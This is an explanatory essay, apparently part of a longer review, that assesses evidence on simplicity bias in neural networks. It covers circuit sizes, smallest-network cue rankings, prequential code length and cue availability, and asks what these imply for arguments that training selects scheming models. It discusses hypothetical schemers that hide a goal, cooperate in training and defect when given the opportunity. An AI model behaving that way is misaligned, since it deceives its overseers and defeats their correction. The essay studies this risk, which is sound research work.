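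They then applied a stricter test. If the other subcomponents don't matter, switching any combination of them partly or fully back on should not ruin the prediction. A search for the most damaging combination lowered the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. When the researchers required the circuit to withstand such attacks from the start, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and an attack still lowered the probability to 0.443. At 13 bits per subcomponent, the prediction takes about 80 bits to describe under the first test and about 2,000 under the second.

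Gao and colleagues made circuits smaller by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. They counted each neuron or channel as a node and each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge.

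| Task | Network | Circuit | State of the rest of the network during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict "her" | Ordinary | 6 subcomponents | Switched off |
| Predict "her" | Ordinary | 150 subcomponents | Set to do the most damage |
| Close an angle bracket | Ordinary | 14 subcomponents | Switched off |
| Close an angle bracket | Ordinary | 158 subcomponents | Set to do the most damage |
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | Sparse | 12 nodes, 9 edges | Fixed at average values |
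| Close a flat or nested list | Sparse | 7 nodes, 4 edges | Fixed at average values |

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. A circuit's size therefore depends on the network as well as the task. A goal might need a few edges in one network and hundreds in another, and developers train ordinary networks.

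The model relies on the sparse circuits to do the task, since deleting their few nodes severely damaged its performance. The list-closing circuit also helped the researchers predict a mistake. It computes a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal, and the model did fail on longer lists. But the researchers didn't search for the most damaging setting of the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that circuits not tested this way may leave out much of the computation, so the counts of 9 and 4 edges could be too low.

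These circuits complete a pronoun or close a bracket, and none of them contains a goal. Gao and colleagues studied three by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's work to interpret. They also say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### Changing what a concept does

An edit by Bushnaq and colleagues comes closest to repurposing a concept. They found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They kept what it responds to but changed its effect, so that it strongly promoted the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit had some unwanted effects on other text, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better.

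In terms of weights, this edit replaces a list of 768 numbers. Describing it in the model's own concepts takes roughly 30 bits: about 13 to pick the subcomponent, about 16 to pick "o" from a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, and a few more to set the strength. SGD changes the weights and has no access to the shorter description.

### Scoring description length in concepts

The notion does best on the requirement to count only what a goal adds, because *Conditioning Predictive Models* defines it that way. This works only if the two models have the same concepts and each has an identifiable connection between a concept and the model's plans.

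It can also separate models that behave identically in training, because a pointer to hydrogen differs from a pointer to honesty. Current methods for finding circuits would have more trouble doing this, because they judge whether a part matters by whether removing it changes the output. Removing a schemer's goal might make it stop cooperating, but replacing hydrogen with helium in the goal would not change its behavior in training. Such a test could show that the schemer needs some goal without showing which details of the goal it needs.

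The definition is independent of the prior only if the order of the list doesn't depend on what training favours. Counting edges by a fixed rule meets this condition, and so does ordering concepts by how often the model uses them. But if a concept is near the front because SGD easily turns it into a goal, the claim that training prefers goals near the front is true by definition. Carlsmith's most general version, in which some concepts are easier to repurpose "for whatever reason", is circular in the same way unless that ease is measured independently.

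There is little evidence that training favours short descriptions in this sense. SGD is plausibly more likely to connect an existing concept to the model's plans than to build a new one, since that takes fewer changes. But the schemer's goal and the specified goal both use existing concepts, so this gives no reason to expect SGD to prefer a concept at location 100 to one at location 12,634.

The size of the preference is even less certain. The same pair of pointers gives odds of 1 to 1, 126 to 1 or 16,000 to 1 depending on the code, and an edge can count as one bit or forty. To settle this, researchers would have to find out how a real network encodes its concepts and how training responds to small differences in the number of bits needed to use them as goals.

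## Ranking cues by the smallest network that learns them

Researchers can measure how large a network must be to learn a cue, although nobody has measured how many weights it takes to turn a concept into a goal. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* finds the smallest network that learns each of four cues and compares these sizes with the order in which networks prefer the cues. If networks prefer the cues that smaller networks can learn, that would support the simplicity argument's first premise, that training selects the simpler of two solutions that fit the training data equally well.

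### A card-sorting test for networks

Scimeca and colleagues based their design on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which neuroscientists watch which rule a person uses to sort cards and whether the person can switch to another. They added colour to images from DSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes on a black background. They used four cues (colour, shape, scale and orientation), each with three values.

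In the training images, the four cues always vary together. Label 1 might go with small red triangles, label 2 with medium-sized green squares and label 3 with large blue ellipses, each group tilted at its own angle. Four cues with three values each allow 81 combinations, but only three appear in training. The researchers call this a diagonal training set because those three lie on the diagonal of a grid of all 81 combinations.

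The test also includes the off-diagonal combinations, where the cues do not all agree. When shown a small green ellipse, a network that answers 1 is using scale, one that answers 2 is using colour, and one that answers 3 is using shape. The researchers score the network once for each cue, over all 81 combinations. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour determines the right answer and 33% when any other cue does, because any two cues agree on a third of the combinations.

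The researchers trained three kinds of network: a plain feedforward network, a vision transformer, and ResNet20, a 20-layer network that slides small filters across the image. They trained each kind ten times with different initial weights. All three relied almost entirely on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer were at chance on the other cues, so this test doesn't show how they would rank scale, shape and orientation. ResNet20 relied on colour slightly less, and its scores ranked scale second, shape third and orientation last. When the researchers left colour out, scale became the dominant cue, followed by shape and then orientation.

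The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) states that this order holds regardless of architecture and training algorithm. That claim goes beyond the main test, in which only one architecture showed the full order. The textbook also isn't independent confirmation, because Seong Joon Oh is an author of both works.

The researchers repeated the test on photographs of faces, with two labels and three cues. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No cue was as dominant as colour had been, and none of the three could explain the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where the cues agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect the networks were also using a cue nobody had labelled. A ranking can include only the cues that somebody thought to measure, and the same would be true of a ranking of goals.

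### The smallest ResNet20

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues define the complexity of a cue. They treat a cue as a rule p(Y|X) that gives the label Y for an image X, and write

K(p(Y|X)) = min { K(f) : L(f; X, Y) < δ }.

Here *f* is a model that maps images to labels, L is its loss, δ is a small threshold, and K(f) is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. A cue is therefore as complex as the simplest model that gets nearly all the labels right.

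Nobody can compute this, so the researchers searched only among ResNet20s with different numbers of channels (the filters in each layer) and counted parameters instead of computing K(f). The measured complexity of a cue is the parameter count of the smallest ResNet20 that learns it with a training error below 1%. It was 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. No network they tried could learn orientation, so its measured complexity is more than 273,000.

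The first three figures increase by a factor of nearly four each time. Doubling the channels in every layer multiplies the parameter count by about that much, so the search seems to have doubled the width at each step. By a rough count, a ResNet20 that starts with a single channel has about 1,200 parameters, so the figure for colour is probably just the size of the smallest network in the family. Comparing the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image takes only about a dozen weights, but the measure can't reflect this because no ResNet20 is that small.

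The measure also records the smallest network that training succeeded with, which may be larger than the smallest network that could use the cue. Some rules are easy to write down but hard for gradient descent to find, and that difficulty raises a cue's score even if its description is short. This brings the measure closer to trivial simplicity, on which "simple" means "likely to come out of training". The two still differ because the researchers measured each cue separately, and a network's success in learning shape by itself doesn't determine what it will do when colour is also available.

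### How good the match is

The complexity order matches ResNet20's order of preference. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in 24. The match is suggestive, but it is a single result from one dataset and one architecture. The researchers didn't measure the complexity of the three face cues, which would have been a useful second test.

They did collect other evidence about how common each kind of solution is. They first trained a network to use one cue by showing it images in which only that cue predicted the label. Then they moved its weights a random distance and retrained it. The further they could move the weights before the network stopped relying on its cue, the larger that cue's "basin of attraction".

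| Cue | Smallest ResNet20 | Place in ResNet20's preferences | Place by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 parameters | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 parameters | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 parameters | 4 | 4 |

Shape has a larger basin than scale, although it needs nearly four times as many parameters. This is a problem for the explanation Scimeca and colleagues give for the preferences. They say that simple functions take up more of the space of weights, citing the probability bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues, and that training is more likely to end up where there is more space. They measure this space by basin size. Scale is both simpler than shape and preferred to it, but their explanation implies that it should also have the larger basin.

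The flatness of the loss around a solution, another sign of how much parameter space the solution takes up, doesn't always match the networks' preference either. With the faces, the networks preferred gender to age, even though the loss rose more steeply around solutions that used gender.

The parameter counts also don't determine how strong a preference should be. Colour needs 3,400 fewer parameters than scale. If each parameter counted as one bit and each bit halved a solution's probability, the odds in favour of colour would be 2^3,400 to 1, or about 10^1,023 to 1. Ten runs that all favour colour would be expected at those odds, but also at odds of 20 to 1, so the experiment fits almost any conversion rate between parameters and probability. Code-length measures, such as the one in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), at least avoid the need to convert parameters to bits.

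The 3,400-parameter gap is about 1.2% of a ResNet20's 273,000 parameters, a share that could plausibly affect what training finds. But Carlsmith estimated that a schemer saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion by having a simpler goal, a share about 250 million times smaller. Even a perfect match among the cues would be weak evidence about a gap that small.

### Simplicity or speed

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* also uses the smallest network that fits the data, but as a stand-in for speed. Hubinger says a speed prior would select the model with the fewest parameters that can fit the training data exactly.

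Hubinger then appeals to double descent: as networks get larger, their error on new examples often falls, rises to a peak at about the size where they can first fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. He shows a graph of language models trained to translate, in which the smallest models that fit the training data do worst on new text. He concludes that favouring speed makes models generalise badly, and that real-world data follow a simplicity prior instead.

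Scimeca and colleagues measure simplicity by the same quantity that Hubinger uses for speed. A bias towards simplicity is supposed to favour schemers, whereas Hubinger thinks a bias towards speed counts against them. If his reading is right, the cue experiments suggest that training favours solutions that need little computation, and his example of the coloured shapes would be evidence against his conclusion.

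Both readings have some merit. To write a network down, we have to write down its weights and the code that runs it. At 16 bits each, 1,200 weights take up less than 20,000 bits. A network with fewer weights also usually takes less computation to run, because running it means multiplying by those weights. The researchers varied only the number of channels, and adding channels increases both the number of weights and the amount of computation, so we can't tell from their results which of the two matters.

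If a small network can learn a cue, the cue has a short description and takes little computation to detect. If only a large network can learn it, the cue might need a long description, or it might have a short description but take a lot of computation. Orientation is probably the second kind. A short program can draw every shape in DSprites at every size, angle and position, which makes 737,280 pictures, not counting colour. To find the orientation of a new image, the program can draw them all, pick the one that matches, and report its angle. With a small change, it reports the scale or the shape instead. The Kolmogorov complexities of these three cues therefore can't differ by more than about the length of this program, perhaps ten thousand bits, and they may be almost equal. Yet the smallest networks that learn them range from 4,600 parameters to more than 273,000. A 20-layer network can't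 run enough steps to search through 737,280 pictures, so it has to recognise the angle in some other way, and that takes more weights.

A defender of the simplicity reading could count only programs that a 20-layer network has time to run. This is a sensible measure, but it combines description length with computation. Hubinger's argument requires keeping them separate, because he says schemers do well on description length and badly on computation.

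If both count, their relative weight matters a lot. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a feedforward model that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer uses ten of them to work out that it should cooperate with training, that is 0.1% of the computation it could have used to get a higher score. By his estimate for honesty, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He guesses that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters, though he calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could be too small to stand out from the noise. A schemer would also need less extra computation if it could remember its decision, or reason about it while working on the task.

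An experiment could separate the two readings with looped networks, in which researchers can change the number of weights and the number of steps independently. Researchers would train the networks on data where two cues both predict the label, then test which cue the networks had learned. One cue would need few weights but many loops, such as the result of applying a simple rule many times. The other would need many weights but only one loop, such as whether a pattern is on a long, arbitrary list. If the networks learned the cue that needs few weights, that would support Hubinger's view of inductive bias. If they learned the one that needs only one loop, the bias would be the kind that counts against schemers.

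Hubinger suggests a different test. He predicts that double descent would disappear if the range of available models grew in order of simplicity, starting with the simplest. If parameter count measured simplicity, making networks larger would already do this, and double descent should not occur. It does occur, which is evidence that parameter count doesn't measure simplicity, provided that his explanation of double descent is correct. That explanation might be wrong, because the smallest network that fits its training data also has to fit any errors in the data, and this could ruin its performance on new examples whether or not parameter count measures simplicity.

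### Counting linear pieces

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) ranks cues by the shape of the boundary between the labels. A cue's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the labels as well as that cue allows. One piece is enough if all the positive examples are above zero and all the negative ones below it, while labels that alternate in five bands need four. Since this number depends only on the data, we can calculate it before training anything, and it can't be circular as a training-based measure can be.

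In one experiment, networks received 50 numbers per example, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. For one number, a single cut separated the two labels. For the other 49, the labels alternated across five bands of values. The networks used only the simplest cue. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the other 49 had no effect on their predictions. The result was the same with 249 complex cues, and also when the simplest cue had five bands and the others had seven.

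In another experiment, the simplest cue could give only 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-band cues could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simplest cue and got about 95% of the test examples right. When the researchers removed that cue, the same networks learned the seven-band cues perfectly.

This is much clearer evidence of a preference for simplicity than the match among four cues in DSprites. It also shows that a small difference on some scale can have a very large effect, since the five-band and seven-band cues differ by only two cuts. But a program for seven evenly spaced bands is hardly longer than one for five, so the two cues have nearly equal Kolmogorov complexity, even though the networks responded to them very differently.

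The researchers also joined pictures of handwritten digits (from MNIST) to photographs of vehicles (from CIFAR-10), so that either half predicted the label. Four well-known architectures used only the digits, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. For this task, the researchers assumed that digits were simpler instead of counting pieces. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task and finds that networks generally do learn from the photographs, if one takes the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the features they have learned. A network may therefore represent a cue that has no visible effect on its answers.

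### Availability

A network might also rely on a cue because it stands out. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's artificial data, each example is the sum of two signals, one for each cue. Amplifying a cue's signal makes the cue more available, and passing the signal through random nonlinear layers makes it less available. When both cues predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. If that signal was strong enough, they relied more on its cue even when it was the worse predictor.

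They then put a circle and a square in each image and encoded one cue in the circle's colour and the other in the square's. The network, a ResNet18, relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

The rules "go by the colour of the circle" and "go by the colour of the square" are equally long, and making the circle bigger changed the network's preference without changing the description length of either rule. It also shouldn't much change the size of the smallest network that can learn each rule, since a network can amplify a weak signal by using larger weights rather than more of them.

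Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate formula for very wide two-layer networks. A network with standard nonlinear neurons relies more on the cue with the larger *a* × μ, where *a* is the strength of the cue's signal and μ is a number that rises with the cue's accuracy. A purely linear network has no such bias. For a cue that is right 90% of the time, μ is about 1.28, and for one that is right 85% of the time, it is about 1.04. By this formula, the nonlinear network relies more on the less accurate cue once that cue's signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's.

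Linear networks can also pick up shortcuts for reasons that have more to do with how often a cue occurs than with how complex it is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that when one group of examples dominates the training data, even a linear network favours the feature that goes with that group.

Availability could also account for the order in DSprites. A change of colour affects every pixel in the shape. A change of scale adds or removes many pixels, while a change of shape or orientation mostly affects those near the edge. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks readily learn whatever varies most in the raw data. In its dataset of red and green digits, colour alone accounted for 25% of the variation between images. Researchers could repeat the DSprites test with very faint colours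 to decide between the two explanations. If networks then relied on scale rather than colour, availability would be the better explanation, because faint colours are no harder to describe than bright ones.

The specified goal affects the score on every training example, whereas hydrogen matters to only a few. So if networks learn whichever cue has the strongest signal in training, the coloured shapes are a reason to expect a model to adopt the specified goal rather than hydrogen. They are also a reason to expect it to adopt reward as a goal in itself, since reward is just as conspicuous. This is only an analogy, and nobody has measured the availability of a goal. But Hubinger's use of the coloured shapes is also an analogy, and it works only if networks rely on colour because it is simple.

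### Changing the neurons changes the winner

The bias towards simple functions depends on how the network is built. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) used frequency, polynomial order and Lempel-Ziv compression to measure the complexity of the functions that networks with random weights compute. The most important factor was the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks with ReLUs computed simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With other activation functions, such as sine waves, the functions became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers grew.

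In these experiments, the number of neurons in each layer (the network's width) didn't affect which functions the network favoured. Scimeca and colleagues varied width to find the smallest network that learns each cue. Width determines what a network can learn, so the size of the smallest network is a measure of capacity, and using it as a measure of preference needs a separate justification.

Teney and colleagues also trained networks on images of handwritten digits next to a band of colour, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. They multiplied the input to every activation function by a constant, which has much the same effect as making all the weights larger. When the constant was small, networks learned colour more easily. They got better at using the digit at an intermediate value, then worse again at larger values. The images and labels stayed the same, so neither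 cue itself had become simpler.

In a later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to design the activation function. The algorithm repeatedly trained a network from scratch, tested it, and adjusted the function to improve the result. The task was again to classify images that combined a digit with a photograph. Networks with ReLUs relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then produced one activation function that steered networks towards the digits and another that steered them towards the photographs.

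With long enough training, however, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits, and they never used the photographs as well as a network trained on photographs alone. The preference for the simpler cue thus depends partly on design, but long training brings it back. Developers train advanced models for a long time, so the effect of long training may be more relevant to schemers than the effect of design.

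These results make it hard to call one cue simpler without specifying a network. The smallest-network measure does specify one, which may be an advantage. Researchers could repeat the measurement with each learned activation function to see whether the photographs need a smaller network when the function favours them. If network size and preference changed together, the measure would be a good predictor of preference, whatever its relation to Kolmogorov complexity. If the preference changed but the sizes didn't, the match in DSprites would look like a coincidence.

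Language models mostly use activation functions similar to ReLU and other components that Teney and colleagues found to favour simple functions. Attention, which multiplies one internal signal by another, seems to favour more complex ones. An untrained GPT-2 still produced fairly simple sequences of text, so that model's overall bias was towards simplicity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers have explored the role of this bias much less in larger modern systems.

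### Same labels, same number

The smallest-network measure can't be used to distinguish a schemer from an aligned model by their behaviour in training, because it is defined only in terms of the inputs X and the labels Y. The formula takes the minimum over all models that reproduce the labels, including both schemers and aligned models, so it gives the size of the smallest model but not which kind it is.

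Colour and shape would have the same problem if the researchers had measured them on the diagonal training set, where all four cues give the same labels and so would have had the same complexity. The figures differ only because the researchers also used images on which the cues disagree. For a schemer, the corresponding inputs are those on which it would stop cooperating. One could write down what a schemer would do on those inputs, add these examples to the training data, and look for the smallest network that learns the combined set.

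The size of the smallest network that learns a cue would describe the behaviour, and a network can learn to misbehave on cue without having any long-term goal. A table of triggers and responses might be smaller than a schemer. The result would also depend on which opportunities to defect the researchers included, and a real schemer's response to those opportunities would depend on its goal, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

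Even with the right examples, the measure would also count the world model that the two models share, because each network is trained from scratch. If their goals differ by as little as Carlsmith estimates, a search that roughly quadruples the parameter count at each step would give both models the same network size.

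## Ranking cues by how well they compress the labels

Ranking cues by code length avoids converting parameters into bits. It treats learning as data compression and measures both a cue's complexity and its mistakes in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same set of images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. With no model and two equally likely labels, it takes one bit. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to about 0.15 bits.

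### Sending labels with a model

In a two-part code, Alice first sends the model and then uses it to encode the labels:

code length = L(model) + Σ −log₂ p(label | image).

L(model) is the number of bits that describe the model, and the sum runs over all the images. A complicated model is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the labels than its own description takes. This code is very wasteful for neural networks if Alice sends the weights as they are. At 16 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 16 million bits, whereas 60,000 labels with ten possible values take only about 200,000 bits without any model. Alice could round the weights to save space, but the result would then depend on how coarsely she rounded.

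A prequential code avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure, down to the random seed. Alice sends the first batch of labels without using a model. Both train on that batch and end up with the same network, which Alice uses to encode the second batch. They retrain on both batches, she encodes the third, and so on. By the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice.

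In an invented example, Alice sends the labels for 800 images in four batches, and each image has one of two possible labels. In one version of the data only colour predicts the label, and in the other only shape does.

| Batch | Labels | Colour: bits per label | Colour: bits | Shape: bits per label | Shape: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
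| 3 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Total | 800 | | 138 | | 390 |

Suppose that after training on all 800 images, each network needs 0.01 bits per label, or 8 bits for the whole set. Subtracting those 8 bits from each network's total leaves 130 bits for colour and 382 for shape, which researchers treat as the model cost of each cue. On a graph of bits per label against labels sent, the model cost is the area between the curve and its final level. A cue is therefore simple if the network learns it from few examples.

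Batch size limits the precision of the estimate. The first 100 labels take 100 bits whichever cue predicts them, even if the network could have learned the colour rule from the first five.

### What the model cost measures

Every bit Alice sends encodes a label, so it isn't obvious that the 130 bits describe a model. Yang and colleagues prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the average model cost is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels almost perfectly without memorising them so thoroughly that the weights reveal them. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network.

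The theorem doesn't help much in comparing cues. Its description length for a set of weights depends on how often training would produce them if the images stayed the same and the labels varied, so weights that training is likely to produce get short descriptions. This is close to trivial simplicity. And if the images fully determine the labels, as they do in many cue-choice experiments, the labels can't vary, so the description length is zero for every cue.

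Yang and colleagues also trained 540 image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.92 between model cost and the gap between test error and training error. This is less surprising than it sounds, because each batch is new to the network when Alice encodes it, so the model cost is itself the total error on new data minus the total error on training data.

For an idealised Bayesian learner, the link between code length and the prior is exact. Suppose the learner starts with a prior over rules that each assign a definite label to every image, and discards any rule that disagrees with a label it receives. The total number of bits needed to send the labels is then −log₂ of the total prior probability of the surviving rules. If that probability is one in 1,024, Alice sends ten bits, however many labels there are.

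A short code therefore means the learner was already inclined to find that kind of rule. As with the smallest-network measure, the claim that training favours short codes has content only if researchers measure each cue separately and then predict which one a network will use when several are available.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, made such predictions and tested them. They propose that training selects the model with the lowest value of

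model cost + N × excess data cost,

where N is the number of training examples. The excess data cost is the average number of extra bits per label that the model needs compared with the best possible predictor. With few examples the model cost dominates, so a simple cue wins even if it is often wrong. With many examples the errors add up, and a more accurate cue wins even if it is complicated.

The networks classified handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. The images were split into two groups. In one, green went with the label for low digits and red with the label for high digits, and in the other the colours were reversed. Colour alone was therefore useful only if one group was larger than the other. Some versions of the task also added a watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the right edge of the image. Each group had its own set of random watermarks, so a network that memorised them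 could identify an image's group and then use the colour to get the label.

In the first of two main experiments, one group made up 75% of the images and there were no watermarks. The digit always gave the right label, and colour gave it 75% of the time. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when data are scarce and the digit when there are more. In the second experiment, the groups were equally large, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels and matched the colours to the flipped labels. The digit was then right 85% of the time, while colour and watermark together were always right. But a network had to memorise 100 watermarks to use that combination, so the theory predicts that it will rely on the digit until it has a lot of data.

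To estimate how many bits it takes to describe a model that uses a given cue, the researchers shuffled everything else in the images so that only this cue predicted the label. They then trained networks from scratch on larger and larger samples and calculated the prequential code length. They tested these networks on images from the original task to find how many bits it takes to encode the labels with the model's help. They also included partly trained networks among the candidates, because a rough idea of a digit's shape takes fewer bits to describe than a precise one. The predicted switch comes at the number of examples where a model that uses a different cue first has the lowest total number of bits.

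Separately, they trained networks on the original task and tested which cue each one used by shuffling one cue at a time among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. The observed switch is the number of examples at which shuffling the new cue starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in absolute terms. Networks abandoned colour with less data when it was less reliable, and switched to watermarks later when there were more watermarks to memorise. Predicting these amounts is a harder test than matching the order of four cues, as the smallest-network measure did.

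Networks could also switch cues without preferring simplicity, if they just use the most accurate cue they have learned so far. A network that has seen 50 images can't have memorised 100 watermarks, so it will rely on the digit whether or not it favours simple solutions. Model cost reflects how many examples a network needs to learn a cue, so the predicted and observed switches would still rise together. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar notion of complexity in a theory of language models, the number of examples needed to learn a feature. They assume that shortcuts need far fewer examples than genuine reasoning, but don't measure this.

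The networks in the digit experiments had only two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Larger ones would have taken a lot of compute, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

### When two models fit equally well

The number of examples at which training should switch from one model to another follows directly from the formula. Let A be a simple model and B a more accurate but more complicated one. Write *m* for model cost and *d* for excess data cost per example. The totals are equal when

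m_A + N × d_A = m_B + N × d_B,

so the switching point is

N* = (m_B − m_A) / (d_A − d_B).

If B's model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than A's but saves 0.01 bits per example, training should switch from A to B at 100,000 examples. In the digit task, a network that uses only colour needs about 0.81 bits per label, because it is wrong a quarter of the time. A perfect digit reader that took 1,000 more bits to describe would overtake it after about 1,200 examples.

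| Bits saved per example | N* if model costs differ by 1,000 bits | N* if model costs differ by 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 0 | Never | Never |

As the saving per example approaches zero, the switching point grows without limit. If both models fit the training data equally well, no amount of data of the same kind will make training switch, and the choice depends only on how many bits it takes to describe each model. The simplicity argument describes this case, because the schemer and the aligned model give the same answers in training, so encoding the labels takes the same number of bits with either model.

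The formula also sets how much a difference in complexity matters, because a bit used to describe the model counts exactly as much as a bit used to describe its errors. An ideal compressor always picks the lower total, even if the difference is one bit. Under Hubinger's rule, one bit would only make the simpler model twice as likely.

But the two models have to fit the data almost exactly equally well. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand on a single example needs about ten bits to encode that answer. If the schemer takes ten fewer bits to describe than the aligned model, one such slip in all of training cancels its advantage, unless the aligned model slips too. Carlsmith's upper limit of 50 parameters, at one bit each, would offset five slips. Hubinger's pessimistic figure of 10,000 bits would offset about a thousand. The schemer could slip while working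 out that it should cooperate, and the aligned model could slip if its stored goal differs slightly from the specified one.

The argument also assumes that training minimises the sum of the two terms. Standard training minimises errors, sometimes with a penalty such as weight decay, but it doesn't count the length of the model's description. Marty and colleagues offer the formula as a description of how networks behave, and they tested it at switches between cues that differed in accuracy. A network that used the most accurate cue it had learned so far could switch in much the same places, but it would have no preference between two learned cues that fitted the data equally well. Applying the formula to equally accurate cues is therefore an extrapolation from their results.

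The digit experiments also give little reason to expect a clear preference between two models that fit the labels equally well and differ by only ten bits in description length. The total description length, model plus labels, is almost the same for both at every size of dataset. The ideal compressor drops one cue completely when it adopts another, but the trained networks changed over gradually and could rely partly on both cues around the predicted switch.

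Finally, the formula ignores the order in which a network learns things. Like the theory behind the learning coefficient, it also assumes independent training examples, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

### Code length in pretrained networks

Researchers have tested the equal-fit case in language models, using code lengths that account for what the models already know. The method comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the network represents the property, but it may be weak evidence if the probe is large enough to memorise arbitrary facts about words.

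To show the problem, Voita and Titov compared real parts of speech with random tags. Each word kept the same random tag wherever it appeared. A probe reading the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, predicted 93.7% of the real tags correctly and 96.3% of the random ones. But the prequential code was shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Without any model, the 950,000 tags would have taken about 5.2 million bits.

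They also used a refined two-part code, which saves bits on weights whose exact values don't matter and removes neurons the probe doesn't need. The results were similar. The probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the one for the random tags kept 214 and 137. In this case at least, the cue with the shorter code was also the one a smaller network could learn.

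Lovering, Jha and colleagues asked whether code length predicts which cue a model will use after fine-tuning (*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, 2021). In their experiments, a target cue always gives the right label, and a spurious cue usually accompanies it. They measured the code length of each cue separately and divided the spurious cue's by the target's. A high ratio means the target is relatively easy to extract. They then varied how many training examples contained the spurious cue without the target, since these examples show which cue is reliable.

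The first experiment trained a network from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was the presence of the number 2, which took roughly 400 bits to encode. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which took 290 bits, the network learned to ignore the spurious cue even if only one training example in a thousand contradicted it. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, which took about 398,000 bits, the network failed to rely on the target even if a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious cue.

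The figure of 398,000 bits is odd because Alice could have sent the 200,000 labels without a model at one bit each. Lovering and colleagues explain that networks trained on the early batches overfitted and made confident mistakes on the next ones. So a prequential code can be much longer than the shortest description of a cue, and its length depends on how well the training procedure works with small samples.

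For the main experiment, they fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target cue was a rule of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious cue was a more superficial feature, such as sentence length or the presence of a particular word. For each of 20 pairs of cues, they found the smallest share of informative examples with which the model learned to rely on the target, and compared it with the ratio of code lengths.

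| Model | Rank correlation between the target's relative ease of extraction and the evidence needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the target was to extract, the less evidence the models needed to use it. When it was easier to extract than the spurious cue, they tended to use it even if the two always occurred together in training. Both cues then fit the training data perfectly, so this is the equal-fit case, and the models favored the cue with the shorter code. Unlike the switches in the digit task, this result can't come from a difference in the cues' accuracy. It is therefore the better evidence for the simplicity argument's first premise, although Lovering and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a cue.

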